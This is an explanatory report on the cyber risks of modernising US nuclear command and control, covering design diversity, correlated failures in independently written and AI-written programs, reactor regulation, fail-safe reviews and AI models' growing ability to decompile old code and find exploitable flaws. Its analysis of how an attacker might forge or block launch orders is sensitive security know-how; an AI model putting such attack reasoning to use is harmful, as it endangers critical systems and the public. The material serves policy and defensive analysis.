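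Nobody outside the government knows which figure is closer. The Defense Science Board's 2013 study, which Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer quote in a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, found the government "not prepared to defend against this threat". The clearest test of the Minuteman system was a review that President Obama ordered after the Wyoming outage, which produced an 88-page report called "Red Domino", dated December 2011. Blair, relying on officials involved in the investigation, wrote that investigators found internet connections through which hackers could have disabled the missiles for days or weeks by shutting down their guidance systems. Robert Morris, a retired Air Force colonel who helped write the report, told VICE News that "everything came back clean". The report remains classified, so outsiders can't check either account.

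However, weak detection is not evidence that an intrusion took place. A new system would have no track record at all, so its advocates have to rely on test results.

### What the modernizers have to prove

Advocates of replacement must first show that the military will carry out the hardening it designs. Johnson (2018) reported that an inspector general's investigation of the missile defense system found unencrypted classified flash drives, servers without locks and software flaws unrepaired since 1990. Missile defense is separate from NC3, but the same department runs both, and none of those failures came from a lack of modern technology. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Cybersecurity* (2026), announced in January, is meant to assess how well the department is reducing cyber risks to its high-risk NC3 systems. Its findings could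 bear on this question more directly than anything now public.

Each new connection also needs a justification separate from the case for new equipment. Replacing worn-out parts or improving weak authentication does not require a larger network. In 2017, Pentagon advisers similarly warned that new nuclear systems should not be "networked by default".

Two of the upgrades that Davis described to the Senate show the difference. One is a new very low frequency receiver that works with newer cryptographic standards. The case for it is strong because it replaces aging hardware and protects messages better while keeping the channel narrow. The other combines several older mission-planning systems into a single tool that staff can use together in real time. It may give a president better options sooner, but it also puts in one place what an intruder would previously have had to find in several.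 Its advocates need to show that the gain in speed is worth this risk and that defenders would notice an intruder in time.

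## The case for combining unlike systems with an analog fallback

Some specialists would avoid relying entirely on either the isolation of an old command network or the hardening of a new one. They would send the launch order over several channels that work in different ways, so that whatever stops one leaves another running. Engineers call this **design diversity**. It guards against **common-mode failure**, in which several supposedly separate systems fail from one shared cause. One of the channels would be an **analog fallback**, a non-digital or very simple channel for use when the digital ones fail or cannot be trusted.

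In a memo to the Biden administration for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Erica Borghard proposed reviewing the nuclear forces and NC3 to find where the risks and consequences are greatest, and requiring analog or other resilient, redundant systems there. She also wanted one Pentagon office to continuously check nuclear systems for vulnerabilities and fix them quickly. She assumed that most of the system would be digital and left the choice of exceptions to the review.

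Borghard also warned that finding an intruder in a critical network could lead to escalation even if the intruder hadn't attacked anything. A fallback might reduce this risk, because leaders who still trust one channel are under less pressure to act before they lose the others.

In *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* (2021), Herbert Lin proposes first defining the minimum that nuclear command must be able to do, roughly the most important jobs of the thin line. That minimum might leave out sending new targets to bombers in flight or receiving their crews' reports on what they had hit. Designers could build a simple working system around the minimum and add other features later. They could also build an entirely independent backup that provides the same minimum, for use if an attacker compromised the main system.

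### Why a second copy may not help

In *A Rubicon*, a 2018 essay for the Hoover Institution, the security specialist Dan Geer argues that the value of a spare depends on what causes the failure. A second copy helps when parts wear out at random, since both are unlikely to break at once. But he thinks it adds to the risk when "sentient opponents" cause the failure, because it has the same flaw as the first.

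Geer's claim is stronger for the "never" half of the always/never rule than for the "always" half. Each extra copy gives an attacker another chance to forge an order, since compromising one terminal may be enough. But blocking an order requires stopping every copy, so identical spares don't make blocking easier, even though one exploit may work on all of them. Identical spares also still protect against bombs, which destroy terminals one site at a time.

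Geer recommends a second mechanism that does the same job but doesn't fail in the same ways as the first. He thinks manual mechanisms almost always meet that test and software mechanisms almost never do. In one of his examples, researchers disclosed a weakness in the Wi-Fi security standard in 2017 that affected products from many manufacturers because they had all followed the standard correctly. In another, the Meltdown and Spectre flaws appeared in processors from competing chipmakers who had arrived at similar designs. Buying from two suppliers would not have protected a customer from either problem.

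### Channels that already differ

American nuclear command already uses design diversity in missile warning and in the transmission of launch orders, which can take routes that depend on different things.

| Channel | What it can do without | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Landlines and undersea cables | Radio and satellites | A cut cable or a destroyed switching site |
| Very low frequency radio | Cables and satellites | Loss of the few large shore transmitters and the relay aircraft |
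| Airborne launch control | Underground launch centers and their cables | Loss or grounding of the aircraft |
| Couriers | Electronics | Distance and time |

According to Cortino and Murphy, some of the landlines are ordinary phone lines, and the network relies partly on commercial infrastructure. They also describe the Emergency Rocket Communications System, which the Air Force retired in 1991. It would have launched a radio transmitter on a missile to broadcast launch codes if leaders had no other way to send them. The Air Force is upgrading its airborne launch control equipment to work with Sentinel.

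Couriers are the least digital channel and the least useful in an emergency. Nobody could drive an order to a missile field before the attacking missiles landed, and public descriptions of American NC3 do not list couriers as a way to send orders. Couriers make more sense for delivering what crews need in advance, such as sealed codes, or for carrying messages between surviving headquarters in a war that lasted for days.

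These channels are less independent than the table suggests. The E-6B serves two of them, so a fault that grounded the fleet would weaken both. Splitting its jobs between two new aircraft, as planned, will cost more but should make the channels more independent. The channels also carry the same message. If an intruder altered an order at the command center before encryption, every channel might transmit the altered order without error.

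### What a shared cause does to the odds

Suppose an order can travel over two channels, and each fails 1 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose 5 percent of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both. That cause occurs with probability 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. Each channel fails from other causes with probability 0.0095, and both do so at once with probability 0.0095 × 0.0095, or about 0.00009. The total is about 0.0006, six times the figure for independent channels, and most of it comes from the shared cause.

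Adding a third channel with the same weakness barely helps. Three fully independent channels would all fail 1 time in a million, but the shared cause would still disable all three about 1 time in 2,000. Removing shared causes helps more. Cutting them from 5 percent of failures to 1 percent lowers the chance that both channels in a two-channel system fail to about 1 in 5,000.

These numbers apply to accidental failures and can badly mislead anyone planning for an attack. A shared flaw may almost never cause a failure by chance because only a rare combination of inputs triggers it. An attacker can search for that combination, keep it secret and use it when it matters most. Both channels then fail together almost every time. The important number is the chance that an attacker has found a shared flaw and can reach it on both channels. If that is 10 percent, the chance of losing both in an attack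 is at least 10 percent, about 170 times the average just calculated.

Nobody can estimate that number from a maintenance log, because the flaw may never have caused a failure. AI vulnerability discovery probably raises it for channels whose software an attacker can obtain, but it has much less effect on a channel with no software. This is the best argument for making at least one channel analog rather than just using two brands of computer.

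### Separate programmers, shared mistakes

Software engineers have tested whether separate design leads to separate failures. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without consulting each other, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The original argument for this method depended on the assumption that programmers working separately make unrelated mistakes. The best-known test of that assumption is Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

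Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a missile defense program that read simulated radar data and determined whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more and compared every output with that of a trusted version.

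Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99 percent of the cases. But on 1,255 cases, at least two programs failed. Independent failures at the same rates would have produced about 126 such cases. On two cases, eight programs failed.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but can give a different answer at a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either zero or 180 degrees. About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs, and the shared faults occurred at both universities. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

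They were cautious about generalizing from the result because the programs were short (327 to 1,004 lines), most of the students had little professional experience, and there was only one problem. They concluded that failures had not been independent in this case and that a voting system might therefore be less reliable than theory predicted, but they did not conclude that voting was useless.

Supporters of the method objected anyway. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped invent it, called the experiment's programming process casual and conjectured that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults. His own group had written six versions of a flight-control program and found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

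Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a voter compares outputs, and that two different faults can produce wrong outputs on the same input. Counting identical faults therefore does not test independence, and the UCLA group had not published the failure data needed to test it. A NASA-led team had meanwhile tested 20 programs, developed at four universities by a method close to UCLA's, and had also rejected independence. Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument on independence.

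But their data also supports a version of what Avizienis wanted. The average program in their 1986 experiment failed on 0.07 percent of cases, and the average group of three failed on 0.004 percent. In the NASA experiment, the rate fell from 0.6 percent to 0.02 percent. Voting made the software many times more reliable, although if the programs in the 1986 experiment had failed independently, groups of three would have failed on only about one case in a million.

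In their reply, Knight and Leveson also thought the UCLA specification had made the programs nearly the same. It ran to 64 pages and prescribed the algorithms, partly so that the versions could compare intermediate results. Nuclear channels face a similar pressure toward uniformity, because crews can compare two orders more easily if both arrive in one format. But the software that reads that format is then a likely place for a shared flaw.

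More testing will not settle how independent such systems are. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need.

### Versions written by AI

N-version programming remained rare partly because N versions cost about N times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) observes that AI has greatly reduced that cost. If AI models also made unrelated mistakes, a government could afford several versions of its most important programs.

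So far, programs written by different AI agents do not fail independently. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students, using the original specification, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million further cases, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. The usual mistake was to draw the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from different companies made this mistake, in all three languages.

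Voting still helped a great deal. On average, a single program failed on 387 cases and a group of three on 131. About two-thirds of the possible groups never failed. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group 419 times. Voting removed the mistakes that only one program made but left those that several shared. That is an excellent result against accidental failures, but an attacker would look for the 419 cases where the worst group still failed.

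Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Groups of three programs achieved only 43 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and 27 percent when all three came from the same model. Groups of five did hardly better than groups of three. Rewording the request made almost no difference. Failures also coincided more on extreme inputs, such as the largest values a program must accept, which are natural places for an attacker to probe.

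The more capable models in that study tended to fail in more distinctive ways, so mixing strong models from different developers may work better than these averages suggest. Several of the models were old, and newer ones should make fewer mistakes of every kind. But both experiments measured accidental errors on small, self-contained problems. Neither tested whether one exploit would work against several versions, which matters most to a designer of nuclear systems.

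### What civil nuclear regulators require

Civil nuclear regulators have worked on this problem since at least 1969, when the Atomic Energy Commission asked American reactor manufacturers to examine their designs for common-mode failures. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over reactor safety, uses the term common-cause failure. Its design criteria call for two independent systems for controlling the nuclear reaction. The two must work on different principles, and one must use control rods.

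Digital controls made the problem harder. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), a guide for staff who review reactor designs, explains that most digital systems are too complex to test fully. If several of a plant's safety channels run identical software, a hidden defect could disable them all or activate a safety system when it isn't needed. These dangers resemble the two halves of the always/never rule.

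In 1993 the NRC took the strict position that if a common-mode failure could disable a safety function, the plant had to have a different means of performing that function, or another function that would serve instead. The industry came to regard this as out of date, and the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Digital Instrumentation and Control Common Cause Failure Policy Considerations* argued that the concerns behind relying on diversity alone no longer applied.

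The commission loosened the rule in 2023. Under the NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems*, an applicant must still analyze each common-cause failure, but may now show that it matters little to overall risk or that measures other than diversity address it. If the applicant can show neither, the plant needs a diverse backup. The policy also calls for displays and manual controls in the main control room that are unlikely to fail along with the digital system, though an applicant may propose another approach. In July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed a much broader rewrite of reactor licensing, so the details may change again.

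The NRC's method is the most useful part of this for NC3. Its staff have the applicant assume that a hidden software defect causes a failure and then show that the plant could cope. They do not try to calculate how likely the defect is. Strategic Command could similarly ask, without knowing anything about an attacker's skill, whether the president could still reach the submarines, the bombers and the missile crews if every device running a particular operating system stopped at once. If the president could not reach any one of the three, the link to it would be a strong candidate for Borghard's analog requirement.

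Reactor practice does not transfer completely to nuclear command. The NRC's guidance on common-cause failure covers accidental design defects and leaves deliberate attack to other rules. Operators can also put a reactor in a fairly safe state by shutting it down. Railways have a safe state too. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish signaling system that ran two different programs and turned the signals red whenever their outputs differed. Nuclear command has no comparable safe state, because doing nothing can itself break the always/never rule.

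### The price of keeping a fallback

A separate channel needs its own transmitters, receivers, spare parts and trained people. Lin would also run the old and new systems side by side for an extended period and check the new one's outputs against the old one's. He admits this would add substantial cost and difficulty, but thinks the consequences of a failure justify it. Geer says analog equipment is cheap to keep because society has already paid for it, while rebuilding it once it is gone would be unaffordable. That argument is weaker for NC3, where some of the old equipment is already past repair and a fallback meant to last into the 2050s may have to be new.

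The fallback also has to connect to the other systems, and those connections can expose it to errors and intrusions. If crews type its messages from a screen in the digital planning system, a false entry on that screen goes out over the analog channel too. If technicians add an electronic link to save time, they give an intruder a path into the fallback. The fallback must check messages as strictly as the main channels do, or an attacker could jam those channels to force crews onto the weaker one.

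Crews lose skills they do not use. Geer gives the example of airline pilots, who have become worse at flying by hand as autopilots have improved. He cites a study of the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, which concluded that automation reduces the workload when it is already light and increases it when it is heavy. Nuclear crews would need an analog fallback in an emergency, perhaps after practicing with it only once that year. Geer therefore wants an analog option that people exercise continuously. Lin similarly thinks staff should still be able to plan the in-flight refueling of bombers without the computer.

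The hardest problem comes when two working channels disagree. Suppose an attacker has a 20 percent chance of controlling any one channel and the channels share no weaknesses. If crews obey an order that arrives on either of two channels, the attacker has a 4 percent chance of blocking a real order and a 36 percent chance of getting a false one through. If crews act only when both channels agree, the chance of blocking a real order rises to 36 percent and the chance of getting a false one through falls to 4 percent. Requiring two of three channels to agree brings both risks to about 10 percent, but an enemy who destroys two channels then prevents crews from acting on orders from the third.

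Authentication codes avoid much of this trouble for launch orders, since crews can act on a single message if its codes are right, but every channel then depends on the same codes. Codes help less with warning, because an authentic report can still be wrong. When the satellites report a launch and the radars detect nothing, waiting for the radars is sensible if the satellites are mistaken but disastrous if someone has blinded the radars. If the United States has a rule for deciding between them, it has not made that rule public.

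## The case that no design can be secured well enough

Keeping old equipment, hardening new equipment and combining unlike systems all require somebody to judge that the result is secure enough. A fourth group of specialists argues that nobody can show any system, old or new, to be secure, and that a single failure could start a nuclear war. They therefore think governments should rely less on these systems working perfectly within minutes.

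In *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing*, Borja (2020) applies the argument to American land-based missiles and treats old and new equipment as equally suspect. Pentagon testers examined networks that were several decades old and widely believed to be safe. They found later technology updates that were not in the original design or security plan and could let an attacker in. On new equipment, GAO reported in 2018 that testers using fairly simple tools had taken control of weapon systems and operated largely undetected. GAO named no systems, but its staff confirmed that the study included nuclear ones.

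### What a clean test can show

A system can pass every test and still have a flaw that the tests did not trigger. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, 21 of the 27 programs passed every acceptance test and later failed.

If a system passes n random tests without an accidental failure, statisticians can be 95 percent confident that its rate of such failures is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, and showing that it is below 1 in a million takes about three million. The tests must also resemble real use, and nobody can rehearse a nuclear war under real conditions.

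This rule doesn't cover attackers, who choose their inputs deliberately. Even a program that reads only eight bytes, enough for an eight-letter word, has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs. A computer trying a million of them per second would need about 585,000 years to finish. Engineers can avoid some of this work with formal verification, a machine-checked proof that a program meets its specification, but the specification itself may be wrong. Borja's example is the Mars Polar Lander, which crashed in 1999 after its software, following its specification, treated a signal during the descent as contact with the ground and shut off the engines.

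Borja also describes tests of the new satellite terminals for nuclear command posts and aircraft. In 2015 testers found that some emergency messages "were either not received or contained corrupted content". The program's method of predicting how many faults remained was also unreliable. A year later the method was better, but the terminals failed too often for realistic testing. The tests caught serious faults before the military relied on the terminals, but they could not show how many were left.

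A paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reprinted by The Republic of Agora (2025), argues that leaders need assurances about how AI systems in NC3 will perform in the worst case, and that good average performance is not enough. The same standard makes sense for any software that handles warnings or launch orders.

### What secrecy prevents

Governments have good reason to hide the details of nuclear command, but secrecy also keeps out people who might find mistakes. Independent researchers, who report many of the flaws in commercial software, cannot legally examine a classified launch network. But a foreign intelligence service that steals the network's code can study it for years, now with help from AI. Because of this secrecy, Borja had to infer the missile force's priorities from budget documents, safety rules and published test summaries.

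Secrecy can also cause flaws. Borja and Ramana, in an article published by the American Physical Society, describe new guidance computers for land-based missiles that gave inaccurate results in testing because of rounding and truncation errors in the software. They think the engineers probably had a poor specification, because people without clearance may have to work from an incomplete, unclassified description. That explanation is plausible, but they offer no direct evidence for it.

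Officials can reply that cleared experts do check these systems, but everyone else has to rely on a summary of what those experts found. Such a summary can settle little. The "Red Domino" review, for example, is still classified, and the two accounts of it are incompatible.

### How policy raises the cost of a flaw

A bank can tolerate imperfect software because it can estimate its losses, insure against them and restore its records. Nobody can set an upper limit on the damage from a nuclear war. If a command system has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing one by mistake, the chance over 50 years is about 0.5 percent. If the annual chance is 1 in 1,000, the chance over 50 years is about 5 percent. No government could feasibly do enough testing to find out which annual figure was right.

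Borja's main contribution is to show that the damage a flaw can do depends on policy as well as code. American policy allows the president to launch on warning, which means firing before the attacking missiles arrive. Warning crews therefore have less than five minutes to decide whether to report what a sensor has detected. According to ground controllers cited by Borja, SBIRS detected about 8,000 infrared events a year, of which only 200 were missile launches. At that rate, crews and software would have to classify about 400,000 events over 50 years without a serious mistake. Most are presumably easy, and radar provides a second check, but an error that radar also failed to catch would leave the president only minutes to notice it. The launch order to the missile force is shorter than 200 characters, and nobody can recall the missiles after launch.

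In the 1980 false alarm, the number of incoming missiles on the screen fluctuated wildly, which helped officers see that something was wrong. An intruder who planted false data would try to make it look plausible. Documents released in 2016 showed that testers had never completed a penetration test of SBIRS, a trial attempt to break into the system, though they may have done so since.

If American policy ruled out launching until a nuclear weapon had exploded, the same false data would do much less harm. Officers would see that no explosions had followed, so the same software flaw would no longer be enough to start a war.

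### Designing for delay

Borja recommends ending launch on warning, which would change what engineers have to build. Warning officers would have time to restart a suspect computer or compare its report with data from other sensors, and missile crews could confirm an order through a second channel. Repairs would also be easier to schedule. Taking a high-priority missile off its target for maintenance can now require asking Strategic Command, typically 45 days ahead.

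Physical barriers are another option. Maintenance teams already use pins or manual switches to prevent a missile from launching while they work on it. If the Air Force kept such a switch in the safe position by default, a remote intruder could not use software to switch it back. However, a team would have to visit every missile before it could be launched, which Borja estimates would take minutes to hours. Borja and Ramana would go further and store warheads apart from their missiles, so that a false launch order could not deliver a nuclear weapon. They add that only abolishing nuclear weapons would eliminate the risk.

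Designers also have to decide what a weapon does when communication stops. *Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025), a policy brief for the European Leadership Network, quotes a 1958 Air Force memorandum on bombers that could take off on warning. They would not continue to their targets without a specific instruction, so they would not attack if their radios failed.

Minuteman missiles can also be launched from an aircraft that serves as a backup. Underground launch centers normally send signals that block launch commands from the aircraft, and the block lapses if the signals stop, so an enemy can't prevent retaliation just by destroying the centers. But in the 2010 outage, a loose circuit card stopped the signals to 50 missiles, as an attack would have. Borja points out that the crews could not have stopped a forged command from the air during the outage. A forger would still have had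 to reproduce a valid command, but one layer of protection was gone.

Designers modernizing NC3 could therefore ask, for each function, how long it could be out of service before something irreversible happened. Where the answer is minutes, they could look for a change in procedure that would make it hours. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation similarly thinks governments should use AI in early warning to give leaders more time to decide.

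### Regular fail-safe reviews

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) has a more moderate proposal, which is that every nuclear-armed state should conduct fail-safe reviews. NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* defines these as periodic, comprehensive examinations of nuclear weapon systems to find vulnerabilities and strengthen safeguards, such as permissive action links, against accidental or unauthorized use. A government can carry one out without negotiating with anyone.

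*Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (Andreasen, 2024) mentions possible measures beyond equipment, including limits on the president's sole authority to order nuclear use and a way to destroy a missile launched by mistake. The second safeguard can also enlarge the attack surface, because an enemy who forged the destruct command could stop a real strike.

The United States is the only country known to have conducted comprehensive reviews, and it has conducted two. A commission under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, worked from 1990 to 1992 and set out more than 50 steps. Berghofer traces at least one hardware change to it, the coded control devices the Navy added to its Trident submarine missiles in the late 1990s. The commission's task covered both halves of the always/never rule.

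Congress ordered the second review in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2022, which required an independent study, modeled on the first, of the "safety, security, and reliability" of nuclear systems. According to NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review*, the study was to cover the weapons, NC3 and the attack-warning system, partly to reduce the danger of nuclear use after a false warning. NTI reports that the review ended in 2024 and that Congress received a briefing. Berghofer, writing in October 2025, assumed that Congress had not yet been told the results. NTI's account is probably more reliable, since NTI worked with Congress on the mandate and Berghofer was only making an assumption. She also noted that the Trump administration had said nothing publicly about the review or about carrying out its recommendations. Outsiders therefore don't know what the reviewers found or whether anyone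 has acted on it.

In September 2026 NTI called for new fail-safe reviews that account for AI. In NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), senior director Isabelle Williams argues that three assumptions behind earlier reviews may no longer hold: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment remains central, and that governments can adequately test the technology. She also warns that developers of advanced AI models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand the models.

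Williams is mainly concerned with AI used inside the nuclear enterprise, for tasks such as intelligence analysis and decision support. To address AI vulnerability discovery, reviewers would also need to search the code with models at least as good as an attacker's, and repeat the search as the models improved. A large independent commission is badly suited to that work, especially if three decades pass between reviews, as they did between the first two. It is better suited to judging policies and designs that the organizations running the systems may take for granted. A 2017 Defense Science Board report, which Borja cites, called for an annual assessment of the deterrent's resilience against a top-tier cyber threat. Searching the code at least that often would be more sensible.

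### What a slower response could cost

Advocates of deterrence reply that slower or less certain retaliation is also dangerous. The promise of prompt retaliation is meant to convince an enemy that a surprise attack would gain nothing. The Heritage Foundation's *A Nuclear Posture Review for the Next Administration* argues that without a credible American deterrent, China and Russia would become more likely to use nuclear threats to coerce the United States and its allies. This general claim doesn't show that a delay of some hours would make the deterrent less credible. But people who worry about AI share part of the concern. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* includes both software vulnerabilities and the erosion of an assured second strike (the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack) among the hazards to manage.

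The reply also points to a weakness in the argument from unlimited harm, which applies to a deliberate attack as well as a mistaken war. Suppose ending launch on warning cut the annual chance of a mistaken war from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 but raised the annual chance of a deliberate attack by 1 in 10,000. The country would be slightly worse off. Nobody can measure either change, so the size of the catastrophe cannot settle the question by itself.

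The reply is a strong objection to storing warheads separately from their missiles. An enemy might destroy a few depots more easily than 400 silos, and returning the warheads to the missiles during a crisis could look like preparation for an attack. The reply is weaker against waiting before launching the silo missiles, because submarines at sea could still retaliate, as even Harvey accepts.

Waiting makes the thin line more important, however, because a president who waits may have nothing else left to carry the order. The military could then tolerate more errors in its warning computers but would need to spend more on communications that work after an attack and that an intruder cannot disable in the meantime.

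## Whether AI can break old and undocumented software

Defenders of old launch equipment can hope that too few people understand it well enough to attack it. In 2026, researchers tried AI models on decades-old code, programs whose source code they did not have, and unusual processors. The results give some indication of how realistic that hope is.

To use a software flaw against an old launch network, an attacker would need five things:

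- a copy of the code
- an understanding of the processor and the programming language
- a flaw worth using
- a way to reach the system
- confidence that an exploit will work on equipment the attacker has never tried it on

AI can make some of these needs much easier to meet and still leave the whole attack unlikely. To use invented numbers, suppose a foreign intelligence service has a 10 percent chance of getting the code, a 10 percent chance of reaching the system, and a 50 percent chance of meeting each of the other three needs. Its overall chance is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5³, or about 0.13 percent. If AI raises the chances of understanding the code and finding a flaw to 95 percent each, the overall chance is still only about 0.45 percent. For a service that has already stolen the code, the chance would rise from about 1.3 percent to 4.5 percent. The needs therefore have to be examined separately.

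### Getting a copy

In nearly all the published successes, the researchers already had the program. *ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents (models that can use software tools and take many steps on their own) only the catalog number of a known flaw in an internet-connected device. Each agent had to find the device's built-in software, or firmware, get it running and trigger the flaw.

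Although the researchers chose 30 flaws for which the firmware was publicly available, finding it was still a common obstacle. In five cases, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a reasonable plan but made almost no progress because it had not obtained the right firmware. The most successful model, GLM-5.2, did better largely because it kept searching and had fallback plans.

Launch-network code is not available to download, so an attacker would have to steal it, recruit an insider or find discarded equipment that still held it. Buying an old IBM computer of the same model would supply the processor but not the Air Force's programs. AI could help with theft from a contractor's network, since the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. AI would help much less if the only copies were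 on isolated machines.

AI may also make software stolen decades ago more valuable. A spy agency that copied some launch software in the 1990s might have put it aside because it couldn't spare anyone to study it for years. If the code has changed little since then, the agency can now have a model study it.

### Reading unfamiliar machine code

Programmers write human-readable source code, which other software usually turns into machine code, the numbers that a processor executes. An attacker with a stolen program may have only the machine code. Decompilation turns machine code back into something readable.

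In March 2026 Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's Azure cloud business, had Claude Opus 4.6 examine a program he had written in May 1986 for the Apple II home computer. According to Slashdot's summary, *Claude AI Finds Bugs In Microsoft CTO's 40-Year-Old Apple II Code* (2026), the model decompiled the machine code and found several problems. In one, if a user's program tried to jump to a line that didn't exist, Russinovich's code carried on from the wrong place instead of reporting an error.

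The test was small. One Slashdot reader put the program's length at about 120 bytes and pointed out that the Apple II's 6502 processor is among the best documented ever made. Another argued that the test was still harder than one on modern machine code, because models have seen far more modern code in training. A third gave the program to the same model and reported that it missed the flaws Russinovich had described. The programmer Simon Willison gave Claude a larger program, the 39,731-byte Turbo Pascal 3.02A, a programming tool also from 1986. Claude divided it into labeled parts and produced an annotated reconstruction of the code. Willison was pleased with the result, but he had asked Claude to explain the program, not to find flaws.

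A controlled comparison, *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026), gives better evidence. The researchers tested nine models on two compact programs that human analysts had already worked through in an earlier study. One program used a custom communication protocol, and the other stored encrypted files. The researchers gave the models a standard tool for examining machine code, ran each model five times on each program, and scored its written explanations out of seven. For three models, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, they could rule out a score more than one point below that of the best human analysts. The models were also much faster than the analysts. Anyone can download Kimi K3 and run it privately, so a spy agency could use it to analyze stolen code without exposing that code to an American company.

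The strongest agents read large parts of the program and seldom went back to them. That gets harder as programs grow, because a model can hold only a limited amount of text at once. Doria and colleagues measured 4,000 real programs against a limit of a million tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. Depending on the type of software, between 1.9 and 39.1 percent of the programs exceeded that limit even after decompilation. Less processed listings of the machine code were about twice as long.

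The small size of old software helps an attacker who uses AI, although old software has advantages over new software in many respects. One of the launch network's 80-kilobyte floppy disks would hold about 27,000 instructions if it were full of them and they averaged three bytes each. At 15 tokens per instruction, a listing of the whole disk would come to about 400,000 tokens, which would fit in a large context window.

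Rare processors are more of an obstacle. *REBENCH* (2026) tested how well models recover the names and data types missing from machine code, and every model did worse on MIPS, a family of processors common in network equipment, than on better-known ones. *ISA-Bench* (Pola, Majumdar and Balasubramanian, 2026) had models write programs for five puzzle games, each with its own unusual instruction set. The best model solved 56 of 92 tasks, and in three of the games most first attempts were not valid programs. Feedback helped a great deal. On a computer with only one instruction, the best model solved 2 of 31 tasks at first and 13 after up to four retries.

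Pola and colleagues tested only small models with downloadable weights, and writing a program is a different task from reading one. A well-funded attacker could also train a model for a particular machine. *OASIF* (2026) describes such training and tests it on custom instruction sets that three commercial products use to hide how a program works. The models had never seen these instruction sets, but the training improved their results on all three. On one product, a small trained model matched or beat some much larger commercial models.

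*When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (2026) reports that developers mostly evaluate AI decompilers on highly constrained sets of test programs, so laboratory results may somewhat overstate what the technology can do. None of these studies used a 1970s minicomputer. Still, a machine once sold to the public came with manuals, and a model can read them. A processor built only for the military, with its manuals still secret, would protect an old program better.

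### Finding a flaw

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it restricted to selected organizations because of its skill at hacking. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes the company's tests. The testers put a program and its source code on an isolated computer and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to check. If it found a flaw, it wrote a report with a demonstration.

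The researchers assigned different files to different copies of the model to avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times. They started with the files the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then reviewed each report, and human specialists checked the most serious ones before the company told the software's maintainers.

One of the flaws had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that responded to ordinary internet traffic. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

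A second flaw, 17 years old, was in the file-sharing service of another operating system, FreeBSD. It let a stranger on the internet take complete control of a server. The model found it and wrote a working exploit in several hours, with no human help after the first request. Several protections that normally stop this kind of attack happened not to cover that part of the code.

These flaws remained in OpenBSD and FreeBSD despite decades of public inspection. Far fewer people have read launch software, so it may contain flaws that are easier to find. But Anthropic's researchers had the source code for OpenBSD and FreeBSD, and a model trained on large amounts of public code has an advantage on open-source software like this.

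Their work on closed-source programs is closer to what a thief of launch software would face. Mythos Preview first reconstructed plausible source code from the machine code, and the researchers then gave it both versions and asked it to find vulnerabilities. They report flaws that could let an attacker remotely shut down servers, others that gave full control of smartphones, and exploits for desktop operating systems. None of these flaws had been repaired and published at the time, so outsiders could not check them. The company published digital fingerprints of some of the reports so that it could later prove it already had them.

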